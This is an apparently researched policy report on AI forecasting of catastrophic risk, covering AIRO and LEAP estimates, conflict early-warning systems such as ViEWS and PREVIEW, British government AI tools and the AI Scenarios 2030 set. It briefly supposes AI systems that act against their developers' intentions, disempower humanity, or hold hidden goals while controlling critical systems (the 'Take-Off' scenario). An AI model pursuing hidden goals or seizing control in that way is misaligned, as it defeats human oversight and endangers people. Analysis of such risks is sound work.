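In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI. According to the project page, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs every week using the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the sources it relied on most. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the median of the four.

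AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. The models forecast the chance of such an event over periods from six months to the rest of the century, both from any cause and from AI in particular. They also forecast the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity, and the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. These smaller harms don't have to involve deaths. For example, either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage is enough to meet one threshold.

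The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results, from 10 September, with forecasts LEAP's experts made in May and June.

| Event | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
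| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For the next 12 months, AIRO gave 0.01% for an AI-caused catastrophe and 0.04% for one from any cause. The AI models and the experts are fairly close on 2030, but for 2050 the models' figure is three times the experts'. Some of this gap may come from slightly different questions or three months of news about AI. Much of it depends on which models AIRO includes. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, less than the experts, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. AIRO's set of models will change as companies release better ones, so the headline number can rise or fall even if nothing in the world has changed. An official who follows it each week would need to check whether any individual model's forecast has changed.

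Both projects also estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. AIRO's models first forecast the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead. Their median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast instead, its estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP compared two more extreme scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

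| AI-caused catastrophe | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts are conditional on the pace of AI progress, so they don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2050 to a fifth. Rapid progress may coincide with companies racing each other and governments staying out of the way, and a law that slowed progress might not stop the racing. Many of the forecasters did say that faster progress adds to the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but they did not estimate how much any particular policy would help.

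### Why nobody can score these forecasts

If there is no AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast over AIRO's by a ratio of only about 1.04 to 1, because the experts gave this outcome a 98% chance and AIRO gave it 94%. After waiting 24 years, an official would have almost no more reason to prefer one forecast to the other. Nobody could add more cases, as forecasters do with elections, because there is only one world to observe.

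The institute justifies AIRO partly on the grounds that AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, a claim Good Judgment disputes. Even if AI does match them, success on short-term questions with many precedents gives little reason to trust a forecast that something unprecedented has a 6% chance of happening.

Rare events are easier to study in simulations. Lee, Merrill and colleagues used a version of the game *SimCity* to create 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30%. Every model overestimated, though the more capable ones did so less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Good performance on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on rare ones. These results don't show that AIRO's figures are too high,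 since its models are more capable, do their own research, and have given probabilities as low as 0.01%.

Agreement between AI models is also weak evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0 to 70%. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk does not think they have discovered something the researchers missed. Those models had no web access, but AIRO's can search the web and may find LEAP's published forecasts. If a minister hears that expert and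 AI forecasts both put the risk as low until 2030, the AI forecasts may just be repeating the experts' view.

Wording changes the answers too. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That figure isn't directly comparable to LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, and neither is much use in a briefing without its definition. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the MIT study, "catastrophic" could mean more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. AIRO's threshold requires hundreds of times more deaths and doesn't count financial losses. The summary also reports averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, whereas LEAP reports the median expert's answer.

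A few LEAP questions ask members to predict what the panel will later say, so the published answers are not probabilities. On one question, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to judge in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to the rapid scenario. A note on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as a probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An official who mistook the 23% for the chance of rapid progress might combine it with the catastrophe forecasts for each scenario.

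### Questions that somebody can check

One way around the problem is to forecast smaller events that would happen sooner. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. LEAP also asked about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Officials will be able to compare these forecasts with the actual 2026 figure long before 2050.

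It is harder to find near-term events that are informative about the distant risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which experts link forecasting questions in a simple network, so that the answer to one changes the probability of another. In an invented example, an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if a certain warning sign appears by 2030, and at 1% if it doesn't. If the sign has a 25% chance of appearing, the overall risk is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2%. Officials can watch for the sign and score forecasts of it, but they still can't check the 5% and the 1%, so the method doesn't validate the forecast of the catastrophe.

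Ministers also need to know what would reduce the risk. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, brought together professional forecasters and subject experts to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI. They started with four scenarios for the world in 2030, then combined them with forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, considered how much language models might raise the risk of biological disasters and how much safeguards would lower it.

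A forecast of how much a safeguard would help bears more directly on a minister's decision than a single probability of disaster. The forecast proportional reduction may also be right even if the underlying probabilities are wrong. If experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 2% without a safeguard and 1% with it (these figures are also invented), and both figures are three times too high, they are still right that the safeguard halves the risk. But the minister also has to decide whether the safeguard is worth its cost, which depends on the absolute reduction, and that would be a third of a percentage point a year instead of a full point.

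*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using AI forecasts to trigger regulation. A government or outside agency would build several AI forecasters and give them read-only access to the leading laboratories' code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the chance of specific events, such as a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 or 12 months if a company deployed a new model. Unlike today's public forecasters, they would have access to information about unreleased systems.

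But the proposal would make a legal restriction depend on the kinds of forecast that are hardest to check. The probabilities would be very small, so a modest error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The forecasts would also have to be causal. If companies usually hold back models that look dangerous, disasters will be rare among the models they deploy, and an ordinary conditional forecast could make deployment seem safer than it is. A regulator could start by running such forecasters without legal force and scoring them on more frequent events, such as security breaches or failed safety tests.

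## Which AI tools do governments use to look ahead today?

Most of the AI tools that governments are known to use for looking ahead only search or summarise documents, and officials do the forecasting themselves. The main exception is a group of machine-learning models that estimate each country's risk of armed conflict month by month, which foreign ministries and international organisations have used since before ChatGPT. None of the tools in the table is an AI forecaster of the kind that competes on ForecastBench.

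| Tool | Main users | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ViEWS, a conflict warning system built by Nordic researchers | International organisations and governments | Forecasts deaths in armed conflict |
| PREVIEW, the German foreign office's crisis data platform | German ministries | Forecasts conflict deaths; also maps and summarises data |
| Parlex, a research assistant for British parliamentary records | Cabinet Office and No 10 | Searches and summarises |
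| Consult, a British tool for public consultations | Government departments | Summarises responses by theme |
| Scout, a British tool for reviewing major projects | The national infrastructure authority, on trial | Summarises documents and flags possible risks |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, a British set of possible futures | Government departments | Describes futures without forecasting them; not software |

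### From battle reports to a monthly risk

The best-documented conflict model is ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run together. They have published monthly forecasts for Africa since July 2018, and later added forecasts for the Middle East and country-level forecasts for the rest of the world. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests a rival method, treats ViEWS as the field's leading benchmark.

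*ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of ViEWS that estimates the probability that fighting will kill at least 25 people in a given country in a given month. Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program record each clash they can document and estimate how many people died. ViEWS adds up these deaths by country and month, and also by squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. It then combines this history with other data, such as each country's political institutions, poverty, recent protests, coups, droughts and wars in neighbouring countries.

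Suppose an analyst at the end of December wants to know the risk for June. The models have learned from past pairs of months six months apart, comparing a country's conditions in the first month with whether 25 people died in the second. ViEWS trains a separate version of each model for every interval from one month to 36, because the factors that matter depend on how far ahead the forecast is. Last month's deaths strongly predict next month's, while the researchers expect slow-changing conditions such as poverty to matter more two years ahead.

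Most of the 16 country-level models in this version were random forests. A random forest contains many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in fighting last month, and the forest averages the trees' answers. ViEWS then combines the models, giving more weight to those that performed well on data held back from training. If three models put the June risk at 10%, 20% and 40%, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%, or 19%. (These numbers are invented.)

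The version of ViEWS in *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), partly funded by British aid, predicts the number of deaths instead of using a threshold of 25 deaths, which gives a minor insurgency and the Syrian civil war the same alert. This makes the models depend more on accurate records. The Uppsala researchers could not date every death in the border war between Ethiopia and Eritrea in early 2000, so the ViEWS software assigned six months of deaths to June. As a result, the training data included a false total of more than 48,000 deaths for that month. The team noticed the error and wrote a correction for the next version.

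### Better at old wars than new ones

A conflict model can look accurate without being useful, because peace is so common. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87% of country-months have no recorded deaths. A model that always predicted peace would therefore be right 87% of the time while missing every conflict.

A harder test is to beat a forecast that the number of deaths will stay the same. In 2020 the ViEWS team ran a competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, and most of the models did worse than that forecast. They often failed to predict outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

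An early version of ViEWS had the same weakness. It overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in peaceful countries. It kept giving Sudan a high risk during months without conflict in 2017 and 2018, but gave a low risk to Eritrea, where conflict did occur. Its average forecast was close to the actual frequency of conflict, but it was wrong about the cases a foreign ministry would most want to know about. The 2020 revision added models designed to catch new conflicts, and its developers report that it was better at separating high-risk from low-risk countries. But experts at an EU workshop in March 2025 still described new conflicts in peaceful societies as a problem for machine learning in general.

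A ministry that consults several warning systems may not get independent opinions. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that the systems largely agreed on which countries were at highest risk. If those countries are already at war, diplomats learn little from the agreement. It is also unclear how far ahead any system can forecast reliably. ViEWS publishes forecasts for up to three years ahead, but *The geometry of conflict* puts the likely limit of reliable prediction at less than 12 months, at least for methods that follow the recent course of a conflict.

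A single predicted death toll can also hide a small chance of a much higher one. PRIO gives the example of a country where the average forecast is 10 deaths next month but there is a small chance of 1,000. The average would be 10 if there were a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 99% chance of none, or if 10 deaths were certain, but only the first case calls for an evacuation plan. In the 2023/24 challenge, the organisers therefore asked 13 teams to submit a spread of possible death tolls for each country or area. They also had the teams forecast July 2024 to June 2025 in advance, so that nobody could fit a model to the outcome.

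A similar model for AI accidents would have far less training data. Between 1990 and 2020 there were about 8,700 country-months with deaths in conflicts involving a government, and even that was not enough to make new wars predictable. Cybersecurity, which is closer to AI policy, already faces a shortage of data. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025), a report on a meeting in Berlin, records that participants in a session on cyber threats discussed a "small-numbers problem" in the data and the danger of false signals.

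### PREVIEW, and what happens after a warning

The German foreign office built PREVIEW to bring this kind of forecasting inside government. Its machine-learning models mainly predicted conflict deaths, using data on events and on countries' underlying conditions, according to *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung* (Mangelsdorf, 2020), a set of slides by a ministry official. The platform also produced maps, dashboards and written analyses, and an interministerial working group on crisis warning used the results. Mangelsdorf noted that readers liked maps and wanted products they could absorb quickly. The slides give no accuracy figures, so they don't show whether PREVIEW was more accurate than ViEWS or than assuming no change.

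Mangelsdorf also warned that PREVIEW does not use causal models. It can therefore estimate where people are likely to die, but not whether mediation or aid would save them.

Specialists have complained for years that conflict warnings lead to too little action. PeaceLab's *Crisis Early Warning* (2021), a commentary on German policy, credited PREVIEW with raising awareness of what conflict prediction can and cannot do, but noted that early warning is not the same as successful prevention. Bressan (2024) found that the EU's warning system had no mechanisms to ensure sustained preventive action. Bressan proposed agreeing protocols for early action and setting aside money for them, which is the same principle the hospital team's trigger works on.

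*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports on a March 2025 workshop where participants still described policy responses as often reactive. They blamed a shortage of money for early action and policymakers' resistance to algorithms. The panel, which included the German foreign office, stressed the need to document cases in which a warning had led to action. This suggests that few successes had been well documented, even after several years of operational forecasting. Participants also wanted a database of past interventions so that researchers could study which responses work.

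Germany has made more progress with humanitarian aid. In 2021 the foreign office promised to spend at least 5% of its humanitarian budget on anticipatory aid, which pays for help before an expected disaster. It set a target of €100 million for 2023 and met it, according to GPPi, a research institute that the ministry commissioned to evaluate the programme. These figures don't show whether PREVIEW's forecasts influenced where any of the money went.

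PREVIEW's future is uncertain. By 2024 several German ministries were working with researchers on data-based crisis warning, according to a statement submitted to the Bundestag (2024). But under foreign minister Johann Wadephul, the foreign office announced a reorganisation that would dissolve the department responsible for crisis prevention. FriEnt's *Die Strukturreform des Auswärtigen Amts* summarises an article in which Bressan argued that the reform's success depended partly on whether the ministry kept its expertise in conflict forecasting. The ministry was still interested in September 2025, when it co-organised the Berlin symposium for the first time and offered seminars on forecasting models.

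### Language models as readers

In conflict warning, language models have so far mostly helped to prepare data. A project at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is building a monthly index, or "thermometer", of tension between pairs of countries, on a scale that runs from diplomatic accusations to military confrontation. Its researchers used language models to sort reported events into categories, with promising early results. They plan to feed the index into existing conflict models, which would make the forecast.

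GINA, a project at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, tracks diplomatic, military, economic and media contacts between states. Its developers are adding a language model that turns a user's question into a database search and writes an answer from the results. This is a search tool, but they hope to add scenario-based forecasts later. Such tools could improve forecasts indirectly by detecting events sooner and in more languages. They also spare officials from learning a complicated dashboard.

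In early 2025, most policymakers surveyed for the EU workshop said they regularly used quantitative data, but few had adopted AI tools. Respondents cited poor access to relevant data and tools, a lack of training, and doubts about data quality.

### Parlex and its British relatives

Parlex, a research assistant built by a British government team, helps officials judge how members of parliament may react to a proposal. Parliament publishes about 500 pages of transcripts every day, far more than a team preparing a bill can read. Parlex finds and analyses the relevant debates, parliamentary questions and committee hearings. For instance, an official working on a ban on some use of AI could look up which members had raised the subject, what they objected to, and what ministers promised them.

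The government rolled Parlex out to the Cabinet Office and No 10 in November 2025, and the tool has since passed 700 active users. That is good evidence that officials have access to it and some evidence that they use it, though an active user may have opened it only occasionally. Britain's policy profession has over 34,000 people, so Parlex has reached about 2% of them at most.

Parlex searches and summarises what members have said, and officials make any predictions themselves. The record is a sensible basis for predictions, but it covers only members who have spoken, and members can change their minds or follow their party's instructions. Parlex's developers could turn it into a forecaster by having it estimate the probability that a named member will vote for an amendment, then scoring the estimate after the vote. These forecasts would be among the easier government forecasts to check,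 because Parliament's votes would provide hundreds of outcomes a year.

The same team's other tools look ahead even less directly. Consult sorts replies to public consultations into themes. It has handled 26 live consultations and matched human analysts in several evaluations. Scout reads hundreds of documents about a major project, such as a railway, and flags possible risks for expert reviewers. Neither tool estimates probabilities. Scout comes closest to forecasting, because reviewers could later compare the risks it flagged with the delays and overspending that followed.

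### Five futures without probabilities

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, is about AI but contains no AI forecasts. It updates a set of scenarios that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed in 2023. GO-Science produced the update with the government's AI Security Institute and technology department.

For the first set, the office brought together over 70 experts and identified five factors that were important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. It then defined two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every pair of outcomes and removed combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

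For the 2026 version, the team made job losses a separate factor from AI adoption, because people can use AI widely without it replacing many workers. This brought the total to six factors, each scored from 1 to 5. The team then gathered new evidence, rewrote all the scenarios, and added a more hopeful one called Augmented Growth.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
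| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption; few job losses; defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | The same | Freely available models nearly match the best; misuse outpaces defences |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom; people still supervise most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Heavy job losses; most profits go abroad |
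| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race; AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

GO-Science placed the likelihood of each scenario outside the project's scope, arguing that some uncertainty is too deep for more data or calculation to resolve. Probabilities would also be hard to interpret for two reasons. The real future may mix elements of all five scenarios, so there is no clear rule for saying which one came true. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, while their readers are deciding whether it should.

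Without probabilities, officials cannot tell how much to spend on preparing for each future. Suppose a £10 million retraining scheme would be worthwhile only in Transformation Economy. It might be good value if that future has a 40% chance and a waste if it has a 2% chance, but the scenarios don't distinguish between the two cases. A team could avoid this problem by choosing policies that work tolerably in all five scenarios. If no such policy exists, the team will end up weighing the scenarios anyway, perhaps without saying so.

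Scenarios can also become outdated as quickly as forecasts. In the two slowest of the five scenarios, AI in 2030 still has limited ability to produce novel insights and cannot drive scientific breakthroughs by itself. Less than three months after publication, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so AI had already passed that limit, at least in mathematics. A team that uses the set to test a policy should therefore assume that the slow scenarios describe slower progress than intended.

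GO-Science wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared starting point and add detail for their own subjects. For example, a health team could work out what Open Frontier would mean for hospitals, then check whether its plans would still work. GO-Science offers briefings and workshops, and suggests also using the scenarios for contingency plans and early warnings. According to the foreword, departments have already used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, and the summary says those scenarios remain in regular demand. Neither names a department or a policy that changed. On the five-step ladder, this evidence counts as the producer's own report of use.

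### What foresight practitioners do with AI

Scenario exercises are part of a wider practice called strategic foresight. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a survey of 167 practitioners from 55 countries, working in government, business, universities and civil society. About two-thirds used AI in their foresight work in mid-2025.

Survey respondents who used AI applied it mostly to reading and drafting. Of these users, 69% used it to find or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues. Fewer used it for predictive modelling or forecasting. The share was highest in civil society, at 33% of AI users. The survey doesn't separate AI forecasters from ordinary statistical models, so few of that 33% may be asking a language model for probabilities.

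Most respondents used general-purpose products such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and many used several at once. The most common benefit was saving time. The report estimates that basic use speeds up the work by about 10 to 15%, which is helpful but doesn't give governments a new way to look ahead. The main worry was unreliable or shallow output, followed by difficulty checking its sources. Respondents also thought AI was poor at spotting unlikely disruptions because it draws on existing knowledge.

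Only 53% of public-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Government staff also faced restrictions on putting confidential papers into AI tools. These figures may exaggerate the difference in ability, since respondents rated their own skills. The organisers also recruited through three foresight networks, whose members may be keener on new methods than the average official. The survey took place about a year before the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, so opinions of AI's predictive ability may have changed since.

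### Simulating the effects of AI policies

In principle, language models can also compare policy options. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing among measures to reduce harm from AI in the media. They tested it on political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

The method starts with short stories, written by GPT-4, about each harm in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public read the stories and suggested remedies, such as having news publishers disclose their use of AI. There were 31 remedies for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in 2³¹, or more than two billion, ways. A language model takes one combination and rewrites the stories as if those remedies were in force. A second model, trained to imitate the public's ratings, scores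 the old and new versions for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. Each package then receives an overall score:

score = α × (fall in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The weights α, β and γ reflect how much the user cares about each part. Severity counts for 65% of the harm and the number of people affected for 35%. If a package lowers severity from 4 to 3 and the number affected from 4 to 3.5 on their five-point scales, perceived harm falls by 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.825. (The ratings in this example are invented.)

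Scoring all two billion packages would take too much computing, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which scores a batch of packages, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters them to produce the next batch. The packages it selected depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights, it selected a few cheap and popular measures, but it selected many more when the researchers prioritized harm reduction.

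Barnett and colleagues state that the scores measure perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction, so they are not forecasts of what the policies would do. One language model rewrites the story, including how well the remedy works, and a second model rates the result. If the first model's story wrongly shows labels on AI-generated news stopping people from being misled, no later step corrects the error. The Freeciv experiments described earlier are a reason to worry about this, because language models in them reacted as strongly to irrelevant changes as to real ones.

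The cost estimates are also rough. The researchers rated the costs themselves, from low to high, and agreed only moderately with one another. They recommend using the method to find options that deserve proper study and leaving the decisions to people. It suits that purpose because a policy team that would otherwise have considered five packages can look at a much wider range before paying for a trial.

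### Has any government tried an AI forecaster?

Conflict warning tools are fairly well documented. The German foreign office's own slides describe PREVIEW, and ViEWS's developers have published their methods and many of their failures. In other cases the evidence comes from a supplier. ACLED's *Enhancing early warning capabilities* reports that the Dutch foreign ministry uses its conflict data for early warning and forecasting. ACLED has an interest in describing a satisfied customer, and supplying data for forecasts is different from supplying the forecasts.

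Much less public information is available about AI forecasters. The foresight survey mentions AI platforms that make "predictive evaluations of emerging technologies" or simulate alternative futures. These sound closer to an AI forecaster than anything else in this section, but the survey does not say who owns them, whether a government uses them, or how accurate they are. Showing that a government had tested an AI forecaster would require a published contract, an evaluation, or an official's account of the questions asked and what happened to the answers.

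Without such documents, outsiders cannot tell whether a government has never tried an AI forecaster or has kept its trials secret. Intelligence agencies have good reasons for secrecy, because their questions reveal what worries them. Even the classified American prediction market is known largely through interviews.

Officials may also be asking chatbots for forecasts without anyone recording it. Britain retired Redbox, its in-house chat assistant, in 2025 because departments could use commercial products such as Copilot and Gemini instead. Anyone with access to one of these can ask it a question about next year's AI models and get a probability. An ordinary chatbot may answer from a single attempt, without the repeated forecasts and final correction that made the AIA Forecaster more accurate. The official might never learn whether the answer was right.

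## What did policy users ask for when they were given these tools?

James Newport, the former Treasury official who runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, has spoken to people building AI forecasting tools, some of them in government. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, he reports that once their tools more or less worked, they all concluded that users did not know which issues to focus on and wanted "help to identify the most prescient questions" more than a probability. ("Prescient" is probably a slip for "pressing".) If that is right, developers have put most of their effort into producing probabilities, which officials value less than help choosing questions.

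Newport worked with ministers at the Treasury and later ran forecasting workshops with several departments, and so is well placed to hear what policy users want. But the account is second-hand, and Newport does not name the builders, say how many there were or explain how they found out what users wanted. The article dates from 24 April 2026, according to the list of posts under Newport's forum name, JamesN. That was a few months before the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. Newport calls the tools "semi-reliable", and users who didn't trust their probabilities would have had good reason to ask for something else.

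Newport also has a stake in the answer. The Swift Centre runs workshops for policy teams, and the same article complains that funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and research while training that officials wanted went unfunded. But Newport makes a living from forecasting, and so has no obvious reason to falsely report that customers don't want forecasts.

"Help with questions" could mean help with any of three problems. A team may not have noticed an issue, such as hackers being able to reach hospitals through their suppliers. It may have noticed the issue but be unable to write a question about it that can be scored. Or an analyst may not know what to type into the search box. Newport seems to mean the first. Researchers who have studied policy users more formally have found little direct evidence of teams missing issues altogether, though few were looking for it.

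### What American officials wanted from a forecast

The most detailed study of what officials want from forecasts, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), predates the AI tools. It draws on 25 interviews by Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The interviewees had worked in places such as the State Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, some as analysts and others in very senior posts. The interviewers used a fixed list of questions, with extra ones for people who already knew about crowd forecasting.

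Samotin and colleagues, who studied why the classified American market had so little influence, also conducted 25 interviews. The two papers share an author and a nearly identical interview question, so they very probably describe the same interviews. Agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation.

When asked how a report should express likelihood, most interviewees wanted percentages. One suggested rounding to the nearest five to avoid overstating the precision. The interviewers also asked what percentage "moderately likely" meant, and most answers fell between 50 and 75%, with an average of about 56%. Official guidance for US intelligence analysts defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, so two analysts whose forecasts are 25 points apart can both use the word correctly.

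This enthusiasm for percentages is hard to reconcile with Newport's account, or with Samotin and colleagues' finding that 14 of the 25 blamed decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. It began "When someone hands you a report with predictions", so people could say they preferred "60%" to "likely" even if they had never wanted such a report.

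Only two interviewees brought up lack of transparency when discussing why such programmes fail, but most had requests when asked what should accompany a probability. They wanted to know how the platform worked, who had taken part, what those people knew about the subject, and who had written the question and why. One wanted to see the forecasters' past results, and another wanted the evidence both for and against the event.

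They also wanted forecasts to reach them in reports and briefings they already read, such as the President's Daily Brief. Nearly all thought that an analyst who disagreed with the crowd should have to say why. Some asked for a view of how a forecast had changed over time, as on a stock chart, or for forecasts on a regular schedule.

Their advice on choosing questions assumed that the government already knew what mattered, so none of it would help officials who had overlooked an issue. One interviewee would have taken the questions from the National Security Strategy, and another from the National Security Council's requests to agencies. A third wanted analysts to write some of them. Ciocca and colleagues recommended letting policymakers submit questions, which editors would check for bias and clarity.

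Samotin and colleagues also recommended building both a classified and an unclassified platform, but their interviews support this less than they suggest. Of the 18 people whose opinions they counted, half wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both and three wanted only a classified one. One interviewee complained that people had learned to treat classified information as "gospel".

These interviewees were probably keener on forecasting than most officials. Perry World House was campaigning for a new government platform, and eight of the 22 people it named held fellowships there. At the end of each interview, they forecast whether efforts to spread these methods across the US government would succeed in the next five to ten years. The average was 74%. The question didn't define success, so nobody could score the answers. The paper also reports them as the chance that the government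 would adopt a crowd forecasting platform, which is a different event.

Ciocca and colleagues proposed Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model. Newport now writes that Britain has closed its internal forecasting market. This is probably Cosmic Bazaar, though Newport doesn't name the market or say when it closed.

### A Foreign Office wish list

The best British evidence is about AI tools that find and summarise research on past policies. Neither of the two studies below tested a forecasting tool, so they can show what officials need help with, but not whether officials would turn down a good forecast.

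Frontier Tech's *LLMs to improve decision making in development* describes a pilot at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The project team asked 12 international development staff about their problems, then about what AI could do. Staff struggled to find the right documents and had no time to read them all, so they relied on sources they already knew. They also said that pressure to deliver quickly left little time to question received wisdom.

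Policy users wanted a quick picture of their department's programmes on a given subject or in a given region, a way to extract lessons and results from those programmes, and summaries written for different audiences. They also wanted a "critical friend" that would challenge the assumptions in a business case or in a theory of change (an account of how a programme is supposed to produce its results).

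The request for a critical friend comes closest to what Newport describes, because a good critic raises questions the team has missed. The developers began with the first two requests, which are easier to build. The list does not include forecasts, but users were unlikely to ask for them in a conversation about documents from past programmes.

The staff also feared that AI would make it easier to find evidence for a policy somebody had already chosen. Cheap forecasting tools could be misused in the same way. At the price Alexander paid, a team could ask about its favourite scheme in ten different wordings for about $80 and cite only the most favourable answer. It could hardly do that with a human panel that costs thousands of dollars. As a safeguard, the software could record every version of the question and attach that record to the forecast.

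### A year of research on Policy Atlas

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has done the most sustained user research on an AI tool for policy teams. Its tool, Policy Atlas, searches for evidence on what other governments and researchers have tried.

Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* explains how an early version worked. A user might ask how to get more households to install heat pumps. A language model suggested narrower sub-questions, and the user picked some, added others or kept the original question. The software then searched an index of more than 250 million research publications, screened out irrelevant results and listed the policies it found, with their reported outcomes and links to the sources. Nesta was also testing a second index, of about 18 million government and think-tank documents.

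The model also rates each policy from one to five for the strength of the evidence and for its likely impact. For evidence, one means anecdotes and five means a large randomised trial. For impact, Nesta says one means speculative claims and five means strong causal evidence, which sounds like a second measure of evidence quality. On that definition, a policy with strong evidence of a very small effect could score five for impact. Nesta described the ratings as early-stage and was developing ways to test them.

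*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes what Nesta learned in a year of user research.

| When | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Officials, analysts and former advisers from central and devolved government | Interviews and demonstrations of a first version |
| Late 2025 into 2026 | 40 users at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office, with more elsewhere | Used the tool on live policy questions for several weeks |
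| Spring 2026 | Former officials from No 10, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and departments | Interviews about important decisions and the work behind them |

Interviewees asked most consistently for help finding and comparing policy options. They said departments tend to start from a few familiar ideas, and they wanted a longer list that included what other countries had done. They also wanted to know whether each policy had worked, how good the evidence was, what it cost and whether it would suit Britain. Former No 10 advisers wanted a quick check on whether an idea was plausible before they asked a department for detailed work or wrote to the prime minister.

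Speed mattered to almost everyone, though their deadlines varied. One former adviser described having a meeting in two hours, while an economist at the Foreign Office might have a couple of weeks to work on a question. People mentioned saving time so often in the first round that Nesta's team stopped asking whether they wanted it and began asking what would make it happen.

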